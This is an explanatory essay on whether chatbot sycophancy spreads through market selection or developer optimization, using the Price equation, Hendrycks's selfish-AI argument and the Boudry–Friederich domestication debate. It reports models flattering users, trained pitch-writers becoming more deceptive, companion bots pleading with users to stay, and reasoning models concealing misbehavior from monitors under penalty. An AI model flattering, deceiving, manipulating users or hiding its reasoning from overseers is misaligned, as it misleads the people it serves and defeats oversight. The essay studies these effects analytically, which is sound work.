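Chatbots could become more flattering on average because people move to the more flattering ones, or because developers make their models more flattering. Both can happen at once, and one can hide the other. Biologists face the same problem when the average of a trait changes, and many use the Price equation to separate the change due to selection from the change between parents and offspring.

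### The Price equation

For chatbots, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(v, z) + E(v · Δz)

where

- z is a model's sycophancy score at the start, such as the share of test questions on which it flatters the user;
- z̄ is the average score, in which each model counts in proportion to its use, and Δz̄ is the change in that average;
- v is a model's later share of use divided by its earlier share, so it is above 1 for a model that gains share;
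- Δz is the change in the model's own score between the two dates.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive here if models with high scores tend to gain share. This term is the part of the change due to selection. E is an average weighted by the starting shares, and the second term is the part due to change within lineages, such as retraining.

Suppose models A and B start with equal use and have sycophancy scores of 0.2 and 0.6, for a usage-weighted average of 0.40. Users then shift toward B until A has 40% of use and B has 60%, which raises the average to 0.44. Both developers then retrain their models, which raises A's score to 0.3, lowers B's to 0.5, and brings the average down to 0.42.

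A's v is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and B's is 1.2. The selection term is

0.5 × (0.8 − 1) × (0.2 − 0.4) + 0.5 × (1.2 − 1) × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.04

and the change within lineages is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02

Users' choices raised the average by 0.04, but retraining lowered it by 0.02, so the net rise was only from 0.40 to 0.42. Retraining lowered the average only because B had more users by then. At equal shares, the two developers' changes would have canceled out.

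*Price's equation made clear* defines selection as change in the frequencies of things and calls all other change "transmission". In animals, transmission covers the ways offspring differ from their parents. In products, it also covers the changes people make on purpose, so if chatbots are products optimized by their developers, most of the change in them should count as transmission.

The equation holds whatever caused the change, so it cannot identify the cause. *Natural Selection beyond Life* describes it as purely descriptive and warns that chance can inflate the covariance, which is a serious concern with only two models. If B had gained users because it was cheaper, the selection term would still be +0.04. The term would also be positive for anything else that B has more of than A, even something irrelevant such as the number of letters in its name.

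### The answer depends on what one counts

Anyone using the equation has to decide which entities the shares describe. According to *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, selection acts on whatever entity the index i labels in the formula. The amount of selection calculated from the same events can therefore depend on which entity is chosen.

Suppose B's developer trained five candidates for its new version, with flattery scores of 0.40, 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.50. Their average is 0.45, so training cut flattery by 0.15 from the old score of 0.6. The developer then released the candidate at 0.50 because test users liked it best, as OpenAI did with HH, and this choice raised flattery by 0.05 from the candidates' average. B has 60% of the market, so its training lowered the market average by 0.09 and its choice of candidate raised it by 0.03. Both effects are included in the −0.02 that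 the equation attributed to change within lineages. Users' preferences, including those of the test users, raised the market average by 0.07 in total, but the market-level selection term includes only 0.04 of that.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how businesses and app developers choose models. It reports that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one as use of the new model grew, while rival models were hardly affected. This was large-scale selection by customers if each model counts separately, but almost entirely change within Anthropic's lineage if each company counts as one lineage.

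The population under selection can also consist of things smaller than a model. For example, the covariance that Shapira and colleagues derived for flattery treats one model's possible answers as the population. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) goes further and uses the equation to describe learning algorithms and natural selection with a single law. At that level, even the most deliberate training run involves selection, so calling a process "selection" doesn't establish whether a developer was in control.

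A developer's whole line of models is the best unit for telling selection apart from optimization by the developer. The population-level argument is about competition between companies, and a company can reverse changes within its own line without anyone else's agreement.

### What usage data can supply

To calculate the selection term, researchers need each developer's share of use at two dates. The best public records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Switching models there can be as simple as changing a name in a program, so users can easily act on their preferences.

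Shares on OpenRouter change quickly. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic peaked at 50% of use in early 2025, that Google reached just over 40% by the middle of the year, and that xAI took substantial share from both after late August. The ten leading models of December 2025 together had about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February. A new model has no earlier share, so v is undefined for it unless one assigns the model to a parent model or a company.

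A developer can lose market share without losing customers. In mid-2025, closed models, whose weights are not public, handled roughly 80% of the text on OpenRouter. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US laboratories handled only 23%, although their absolute use was still rising. The two figures are not quite comparable, because other companies also sell closed models. Still, the equation would show a steep decline for laboratories whose business was growing, and a developer in that position is under less pressure to change its models than its falling share suggests.

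Some customers also keep using the same model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that most people who tried a model soon stopped using it. But among those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% were still active in the fifth month. The study suggests that these models were the first to solve some problem their users had, and that switching afterward wasn't worth the trouble.

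Many customers rely mainly on one model. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms buying models through Microsoft's Azure service used only one in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of the applications in its sample used two or more models in the latest month of data. Customers who rely mainly on one model can't easily notice that a rival's model is more candid or more pleasant.

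The result also depends on whether one measures use in tokens, dollars or people. Programming grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. A single coding request often includes over 20,000 tokens of input, while someone asking for advice about a quarrel might write a hundred. An average sycophancy score weighted by tokens would therefore mostly describe how models treat programmers. It would be better to weight the score by people or conversations, but OpenRouter's public figures mostly count tokens.

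They also leave out the ChatGPT app, the product at the center of the debate. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million late that year. That growth could mean that 300 million people joined and nobody left, or that 400 million joined and 100 million left for a competitor. OpenAI doesn't publish how many users join or leave, so outsiders can't tell how many left because of changes in ChatGPT's tone.

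### Does anyone measure the effect of manner on market share?

No published study appears to link models' market shares to their sycophancy or warmth while holding ability and price constant. Caoui's estimates of how style affected votes on Chatbot Arena come closest, but they are based on free votes rather than customers' choices.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how use responds to price, speed, delay and how much text a model can take in. Their preferred method compares companies that host the same open model at different prices. This is a sensible way to isolate price, but it can't detect whether a model's manner affects use, because the model flatters its users just as much whichever company hosts it.

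The price estimates also show how misleading a simple comparison between models could be. In Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, a host that charged 10% less than another for the same model got about 11% more use. Across different models, *State of AI* found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. The gap exists partly because customers can change hosts without changing models, but also because expensive models are usually better, which hides much of the effect of price. Differences in ability could distort a comparison of flattering and candid models just as much.

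There are signs that customers want something the studies don't measure. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter by one of the same researchers, reported that programmers stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much and scored 72.9% against Claude's 60.4% on a coding test. Fradkin suggested that Claude might have better "vibes" for coding, but that its brand or the way coding tools worked with it might also explain why programmers stayed.

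Role-play is a more promising place to look for an effect of warmth. Demirer and colleagues found that people used considerably less capable models for it than for programming, so ability can't be the main attraction. Closed models' share of role-play also fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late that year. Price and the freedom to modify open models and remove their restrictions probably both contributed. A researcher could score these models for warmth and sycophancy, then check whether the scores predict which ones gained users after accounting for price and refusals.

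### A market without developers

In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, only the agents' system prompts changed, so no developer was retraining the models. The experimenters ran each version of the market ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

Every agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for each answer. In one market, a wrong answer drew a fine of 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, each token cost one unit, so an agent had to keep its answers to 100 tokens. At the start, the average agent in either market was losing slightly more than 200 units a round. When agents went bankrupt, Claude itself reworded the survivors' prompts and gave them to the replacements.

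A third version, the neutral condition, had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. Prompts still varied and passed from parent to offspring, but an agent's performance did not affect whether it survived or was copied. A consistent trend in this version would have to come from the way Claude rewrites prompts, which is part of the transmission term in the Price equation.

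| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Tokens charged for | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The rise to 67% in the neutral condition varied too much from run to run to be statistically significant. If it is real, Claude's rewrites tend to make prompts more careful, and the effect of selection should be measured from the neutral condition rather than from the starting accuracy. Measured that way, selection raised accuracy by 27 percentage points instead of 57 where mistakes were costly, and lowered it by 57 points instead of 27 where tokens were costly. The 27-point gain probably understates selection for accuracy, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, which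 gave the rewriting less chance to have an effect. The market that charged for tokens replaced 1.99 a round, almost exactly as many as the neutral condition.

Accuracy fell in that market because it was a correlated trait. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more tokens got more answers right (correlation 0.82). The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from how the model does arithmetic, not from the market.

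The agents' ancestry also shows selection. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately kept the market simple. The agents didn't trade or communicate, and there were no customers to complain about wrong answers. They compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a standard engineering method, with earnings as the measure of success. They argue that bad work could survive in real markets too, because buyers often can't or don't check it.

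How far it survives would depend on prices. If one market had charged one unit per token and fined each mistake 500 units, an agent that wrote 443 tokens and was right 94% of the time would have paid about 473 units a round. One that wrote 160 tokens and was right 10% of the time would have paid 610. The more accurate agent would have had the advantage, although both would have gone bankrupt earning 100 units per answer. The researchers leave such mixed markets for later work. For studying flattery, the most useful mixed market would pay agents for answers that customers like and let customers check only some of the facts.

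### Training one model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a different kind of competition. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to write more like the version the majority preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions.

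GPT-4o then checked the texts for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The fault is misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Faulty texts before | Faulty texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
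| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception usually increased, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The gains also carried over to people, at least in sales, where participants preferred the trained Llama's texts in 520 of 925 comparisons.

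The study's best-known figures make the link between gains and deception look more regular than it was. El and Zou's summary lists a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. For Qwen, the 188.6% increase means going from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. But the two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures come from different models. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation comes from a run in which Qwen gained only 2.4%.

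Llama also won more readers on social media while spreading less disinformation, so the audience didn't always reward falsehood. Qwen misrepresented products more often without selling noticeably more. The increase was only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13, so it could be noise, or it could be a side effect of further training. The main experiments had no equivalent of the neutral condition. Comparing each model with a copy trained on randomly chosen texts would have shown how much deception the audience's choices caused.

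If each developer counts as one lineage, all the change El and Zou observed happened within a single lineage. No customers moved between companies, and the competing texts came from the same model. A company that saw these results could stop the training or add a penalty for false claims. Its reason not to would be fear of losing sales to a competitor that did neither, but the experiment didn't include a competitor.

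### When users copy one another

Users can spread a way of using AI without any help from developers. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each had an AI assistant play group games for them. Each user's setup paired one of three models, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with an instruction to favor either the group or the user. After every four games, each user compared earnings with a randomly chosen user and sometimes copied that user's setup.

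Users were only mildly inclined to copy success. They copied someone with equal earnings half the time, and the largest possible difference in earnings raised that to 73%. In one game, players could keep a unit of money or put it into a pot that was doubled and divided equally. Contributors got back half a unit from their own contribution in a group of 4, but about 0.03 in a group of 64. After 2,000 generations of copying, 40% of users in the small groups had the cooperative instruction, compared with 11% in the large ones. Total earnings in the large groups were only 4% of the way from the lowest possible amount to the highest. Selfish setups also dominated the two other games when the groups were large.

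In this simulation, selection between rival products left nearly everyone worse off without any retraining. But the simulated users cared only about earnings. Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty, switching costs and anything else people might like about an assistant, such as its warmth. The simulation therefore supports the general claim that imitation can spread a harmful trait, but provides no evidence on whether flattery is such a trait.

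A model can also change who its users are. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) analyzes prediction systems that are more accurate for some groups than for others, under the assumption that well-served groups grow and badly served ones shrink. The average accuracy of such a system rises even if the developer never updates it, because the people it serves badly leave.

The same could happen with flattery. Suppose half of a chatbot's users enjoy being flattered and half dislike it, and over a year 90% of the first group stay but only 70% of the second. Those who enjoy flattery will then make up 56% of the users, although nobody's taste has changed. If the developer trains the next model on these users' clicks, the training signal will favor flattery more strongly than before. A study of whether the public is coming to like flattery would therefore have to follow the same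 people over time, including those who leave.

### Observations that would separate the two readings

Competition can change models without changing their usage shares. Suppose two developers each fear losing users to the other, and both let their models' flattery rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Neither gains any share, so the equation's selection term is zero and the whole increase counts as change within lineages, even though competition may have caused it. The numbers would be the same if both companies had independently chosen a bad target. To tell these cases apart, one would need records of why staff made the change, such as Turley's "Code Orange" message.

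Other observations would not depend on reading a company's motives:

| What to observe | If competition keeps flattery in place | If developers' own measures produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reduces flattery but leaves price and ability alone | Users leave for more flattering rivals and stay there | Most users stay |
| A developer stops using clicks and return visits in training and release decisions | It loses users, and flattery stays common elsewhere | Flattery falls in its models at little cost |
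| Some developers never optimized for user reactions | They lose ground or start to copy flattering rivals | They keep both their candor and their customers |
| Two models of the same age and ability differ in flattery | The more flattering one has more imitators and successors | Flattery makes no difference to how many it has |

A large developer could make the first of these observations itself by A/B testing a less flattering version with the same ability, speed and price. The trial should last several months, so that people have time to tire of flattery or start missing it.

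The developer's data would show who stopped using the chatbot, but not what they did next. To find that out, researchers would need a panel of people who agree to share which chatbots they use. If those who left mostly stopped using chatbots, the developer would have lost revenue but no rival would have gained any. If they moved to a more flattering product, the researchers could calculate how much market share it had gained through flattery, which is the number missing from the selection term. Because there are only a few large developers, the same result would have to appear at several of them before chance became an unlikely explanation.

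## Is this natural selection, breeding or ordinary product development?

Researchers could use usage records to measure how much market share a chatbot gains by flattering people, but the records wouldn't settle whether to call the process natural selection. The name matters because people base predictions on it. Natural selection in the wild tends to produce animals that look after their own interests. Breeding produces whatever breeders want, such as sheep with more wool. Product development produces more of whatever a company measures, along with side effects. Philosophers, biologists and economists disagree about whether calling user preference a selection pressure is a sound basis for predicting which traits AI systems will acquire next.

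### From selection to selfishness

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the most worrying prediction. It argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, because selfish systems will outcompete any unselfish ones that developers build.

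For the first premise, Hendrycks checks AI against Lewontin's conditions. Systems will vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse successful designs, datasets and training environments. Some systems will spread more than others because companies improve products that sell well and competitors copy them, as TikTok's competitors copied its addictive short videos.

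This much is easy to accept, because Hendrycks requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next. By that test, car designs, musical genres and legal systems also evolve. Whether selection is dominant depends on how strong it is. Hendrycks thinks anyone who considers it negligible has to argue that AI will adapt slowly, with few different systems and little competition.

The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from animals. Lions kill cubs fathered by other males, and cuckoos trick other birds into raising cuckoo chicks. Hendrycks argues that several mechanisms behind animal cooperation would not protect people from AI. Reciprocity lasts only as long as people have something to offer in return, and favoritism toward relatives would lead AI systems to help one another.

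Hendrycks also lists traits that could help an AI system spread, including being useful and merely seeming useful. People reward answers they believe, so a model can do well by telling them what they want to hear. Hendrycks wrote this two years before the GPT-4o update, and the prediction about sycophancy was right, although researchers had already begun to test models for it.

The same list includes self-preservation and the pursuit of power, which require a much larger inference. Users reward flattery almost immediately, with a click or a return visit, whereas resistance to being switched off helps a system only if someone tries to switch it off and fails. Evidence that users reward flattery is therefore very weak evidence that anything rewards such resistance.

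Hendrycks defines selfishness as any behavior that helps a system spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. His examples include technology that makes users more addicted and AI so charming that people would be outraged if someone proposed to destroy it. GPT-4o was selfish in this sense when its users got it back, and a catchy jingle is selfish in the same way. A system that deceives its owners to gain power is also selfish in the everyday sense. Because the definition covers both kinds of behavior, it is easy to miss that the second needs a separate explanation.

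Hendrycks gives a plausible account of how competition could favor unscrupulous agents. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally perform better, and companies that want to keep up with their rivals will adopt it. But this pressure comes from employers who want results, and it would exist even if nobody cared whether a chatbot was pleasant to talk to.

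### How Darwinian is the market for chatbots?

Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks switches between two definitions of natural selection. His argument begins with Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding also meets, but its conclusions hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses with a purpose. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, often producing meek, obedient animals.

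Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argues in an appendix to the paper that people who choose between AI systems face so much competitive pressure that they mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions hold whether or not a person does the selecting, but they insist that having a person select greatly affects which traits will spread.

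Boudry and Friederich ask how Darwinian AI development is, rather than whether it is Darwinian at all. They take this approach from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which grades evolving populations along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, parents pass on their traits accurately but not perfectly, changes are mostly small, and success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Marginal cases include computer viruses that spread without mutating, and empires, which grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. For AI, Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process, especially the choice of which variants to keep.

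The table gives a rough assessment of one example from each of the three main cases.

| | Clearest Darwinian cases | GPT-4o updates | Meta's experimental Maverick | Companion characters made by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Accurate, with small errors | Strong when OpenAI reuses weights, otherwise unmeasured | No known successors | Unmeasured |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small or large | Large | Any size |
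| Ancestry | One or two parents | Mostly one company's earlier models | One company's models | Other characters, fiction or nothing |
| Reasons for success | The individual's own traits | Users' reactions, ability and safety scores | Voters' reactions and perhaps some luck | Users' reactions, placement on the platform and luck |
| Who chooses | Nobody | OpenAI, guided by users | Meta, guided by voters | Users, creators and the platform |

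Maverick is the least Darwinian of these, because a variant without descendants can't contribute to change that builds up over generations. The characters come closest to selection in which no one person or company does the choosing.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection applies less well when companies borrow from one another and lines of descent mix. This is one of their weaker points. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains, bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. Borrowing makes ancestry harder to trace, but it can also help a successful trait spread.

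### One breeder or thousands

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison for AI than evolution in the wild. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, because most choose their own mates. Commercial chatbots easily meet it, because people decide what to build and release. GPT-5 came from such decisions, not from GPT-4 making altered copies of itself.

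Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed them to be lethal, and people have bred dogs that sometimes attack their owners. The outcome depends on what the breeders want, and Boudry and Friederich think competition can lead them to want safety. Airlines became safer while they competed for passengers, helped by regulation and the cost of accidents. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

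The comparison with airline safety works less well for flattery. Plane crashes are widely reported, so passengers can avoid the airline. Someone whose chatbot endorsed a bad decision may never learn that the decision was bad, or may blame something else. Competition is much more likely to reward safety when customers can tell that a product is unsafe.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who distinguished breeder from ecosystem scenarios in PNAS in April 2026, doubt that AI has a breeder in the usual sense. In passages that Boudry quotes, they object that the domestication argument assumes centralized control. Where model weights are public, models are easy to copy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which systems spread. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also continues after release, so a developer may select for docility and a platform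 that builds on its model may then select for engagement.

Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate decisions of thousands of people, many of them unconscious, without a central program. Boudry also argues that breeders with different aims push AI systems in different directions, which makes the systems less likely to all converge on one type, selfish or otherwise. Boudry compares engagement bait to the cigarette and places the blame on companies that pursue profit.

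This reply is strongest where aims differ. A business that wants accurate contracts and a teenager who wants to role-play with a vampire boyfriend will select for different things. But Chai wanted screen time, OpenAI wanted people to return daily, and Arena's visitors voted for the answer they liked better, and a friendly, eager manner could serve all three aims. Some variety survived, since Anthropic's models kept much the same tone while other companies' models became more cheerful. But many breeders with similar customers can move a whole population in one direction without coordinating.

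### Keeping the ones people like

The idea of an unconscious breeder goes back to Charles Darwin, whose *On the Origin of Species* (1859) distinguishes methodical selection, in which breeders set out to change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which they only keep the animals they like best. Darwin wrote that a man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from his best ones without wanting or expecting to change the breed permanently. Two flocks of Leicester sheep, descended from the same stock and kept pure for more than 50 years, came to look like different varieties, although Darwin thought their owners had neither expected nor wanted this. *Getting Back to Nature*, a modern review of how animals and plants go wild again, likewise attributes domestication to both deliberate selection and the unintended effects of people's breeding.

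Chatbot users resemble the owner of the pointers. Someone who clicks thumbs up wants to reward a good answer, not to change how the next model talks. But the dog owner decides which dogs breed, whereas the equivalent decision for chatbots is made by a developer who has collected millions of users' reactions.

A developer can therefore breed methodically for one trait and unconsciously for another. OpenAI wanted more people to return each day, and it also got flattery because a flattering version did well. Chai deliberately bred for longer conversations but didn't need to know in advance which habits would lengthen them. Meta's work on its experimental Maverick was closer to methodical selection throughout, since the company said it had optimized that version for chat.

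Darwin's description fits user-made characters with little adjustment. A person who enjoys talking to a possessive character and then writes a similar one has chosen the first character as a parent of the second. That person probably gives no thought to what most characters on the platform will be like in two years.

Unconscious selection can go unnoticed for a long time because people see only the current generation. Sheep breeders couldn't put a new ram next to one from 50 years earlier, but developers who keep the old weights can compare a current model with its predecessors. Every few months, they could ask all of them the same questions and have people who don't know which model wrote which answer rate the answers for flattery. This would reveal gradual drift that comparing each version only with the last one might miss.

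Boudry and Friederich concede that it can be very useful to think of ideas as selfish when people copy songs, rituals or beliefs without much reflection, because this helps explain how addictions and superstitions spread despite harming people. They find it less useful once people consciously steer their traditions. A thumbs-up click takes a second and little reflection, so by Boudry and Friederich's standard, traits that spread through clicks are only partly domesticated until a developer checks what users are rewarding.

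### Markets that reward success without understanding it

Economists have had a version of this dispute. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that companies can't know in advance which decisions will maximize their profits, and that profitable companies survive whether they planned well or were lucky. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has gas can predict where the remaining travelers will be, even though none of them chose that road for its gas. Other companies may imitate the successful ones without knowing why they succeeded.

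In August 2024, OpenAI released an update without knowing exactly what users preferred about it. Alchian's argument explains why selection doesn't require that knowledge.

The market selects for profit, which isn't the same as being liked. Character.AI, for example, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 despite having many engaged users. Competition acts on the whole business, including its prices, costs and investors, and not just on the chatbot's manner. A rich company can also keep an unpopular model going for years, which weakens selection further.

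In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), Edith Penrose replied to Alchian and others that such analogies obscure the human decisions economists ought to explain. Companies have no genes, and they compete for a different reason than animals do. Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can support, but companies compete because people want profits, so explaining their competition requires the motives that Alchian tried to do without. Companies may also try to change their environment instead of adapting to it.

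Leaderboard tuning strongly supports Penrose's argument. Meta entered a model that it had fitted to voters' tastes, and LMArena responded by tightening its policy. The two companies' aims explain the episode without biology. Chai's training is nearly as clear an example, since the company announced its goals and worked toward them.

OpenAI's motives explain why it wanted more daily users, but not why this led to a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and praised foolish business plans. To explain that, we need to know which versions of the model the company had, how they differed and what users reacted to. These are questions about variation and selection, though a statistician could ask them without using evolutionary theory.

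### When a trait pleases users and harms them

In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a model in effect reproduces when it pleases its customers, because they buy the next generation and help fund it. He thinks this rewards usefulness and sycophancy, and calls the selection pressures on AI models "relatively benign". He makes a major exception for armies, which may pay for models that are good at killing and follow orders. In that case he fears the people who give the orders more than the models' own tendencies.

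Cowen contrasts customers with mates. Some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around, even though such men are bad for them. The preference can persist because their sons may also sleep around and spread the women's genes. Cowen sees nothing comparable in AI.

"Benign" seems fair for the pressure toward usefulness. Whether it fits the pressure toward sycophancy depends on how much harm flattery does, which the post doesn't discuss. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies more highly but were less willing to make amends after reading them. A loose counterpart to the cads is also possible. If a chatbot mainly keeps the users who enjoy flattery and its developer trains on their clicks, the preference for flattery and the models' sycophancy could strengthen each other from one model to the next. Nobody has followed a chatbot's users for long enough to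 check whether this happens.

A pleasant but harmful trait such as flattery doesn't count against domestication if domestication means only that people control which models get built. Tobacco is a domesticated plant under its growers' control, and it kills many of the people who use it. But Boudry and Friederich also use domestication to reassure readers. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply. Flattery does count against that expectation, because a flattering model can multiply by only seeming to serve us better.

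The reassurance also depends on whether the person who selects bears the consequences. A shepherd who breeds a vicious sheepdog may get bitten, but a chatbot company collects the subscription fee while the user, or someone the user has quarreled with, suffers from the bad advice. This conflict of interest is probably greatest for companion apps, where a company can profit from hours of use that leave the user worse off. A leaderboard voter who prefers a padded answer may lose only a minute, but the vote also influences the answers other people get.

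Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to find when selection would favor AI that really benefits people. In the model, helping people uses resources that an AI lineage could have used to copy itself. Benefits to humanity in general don't make up for this, because rival lineages share them. Selection favors helping only if people reward the particular systems that helped, for instance by restoring them first after a failure. If people are too inaccurate at identifying those systems, selection favors no help at all.

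The return of GPT-4o was roughly this kind of restoration, since users demanded a model they felt had been good for them. A novelist who wrote well with it was probably right about that, but someone it had flattered into a bad decision might have made the same demand and would have been rewarding the wrong trait. Lo and Zhao also point out that evaluating AI systems takes effort, while the benefits may go to everyone. People therefore have a reason to leave the evaluation to others, and few users will test a chatbot for sycophancy before they subscribe.

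### Judging a model by its behavior

Even well-intentioned breeders must be able to tell which animals to breed. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that tests of increasingly complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", or based on outward behavior. Such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 8,000 times a week.

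Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by appearance and behavior for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. Boudry accepts that this is "not without risk". For example, breeding has sometimes made potatoes poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene, as Boudry's earlier paper with Friederich describes. A farmer can't always see that in the plant, so the example supports Müller and colleagues more than Boudry.

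Staff noticed that something was wrong with HH by talking to it, and an ordinary sycophancy test would probably have caught the flattery, so it was not hidden like a dormant gene. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users is a better example of a hidden fault, because it gave harmful advice to only 2% of users and standard tests often showed no change.

Working harder doesn't help a breeder who has the wrong standard. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, another paper by Lo and Zhao, demonstrates this with a lineage whose members choose between two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, and only those who chose it have offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members choose it. If a share f choose it instead, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth in each generation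 falls by

p · ln(p/f) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.5, but a faulty evaluation favors a share of 0.8. The loss is then about 0.22, so the lineage's typical growth factor per generation is only about exp(−0.22), or 80%, of the best possible. If its members try out more variants, they reach the wrong share sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Similarly, a developer that trains on more clicks may get better at earning clicks without getting better at helping people. Natural selection can eventually correct the lineage's error because it acts on real outcomes, but this may be slow.

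In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, penalties for selfish behavior must be strong enough to discourage it, but not so strong that evading detection becomes the better strategy. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior visible in their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models learned to conceal it. A developer that penalized only gushing praise might similarly end up with a model that flatters in a measured tone.

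### Self-preservation and dominance

None of the three cases shows users selecting for AI that resists human control. The GPT-4o case comes closest to Hendrycks's prediction that people will protect systems they have become attached to. Users' protests kept the model in ChatGPT for another six months, but OpenAI then retired it, and no published evidence suggests that its successors are better at getting people to protect them. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance give it a reason to select against that trait.

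Some companion chatbots pleaded with users to stay or described physically holding them back, which sounds more like self-preservation. But in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, such replies made people much more inclined to quit the app, so a company that cared about retention would try to breed out this domineering trait.

Leaderboard tuning provides even less support. The two versions of Maverick had very different styles but hardly differed on refusals or harmful content.

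Boudry goes further and denies that a chatbot can deceive people in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in deceiving them. This claim is too strong when applied to flattery. OpenAI chose to release HH partly because test users liked it, so its spread did depend on pleasing people, whether or not its praise was deserved. But one round of selection can't build a complex strategy for survival. Boudry and Friederich argue that a Darwinian account of deception would need many generations of AI, each slightly more selfish than the last, without an effective response from developers, whereas OpenAI withdrew HH within days.

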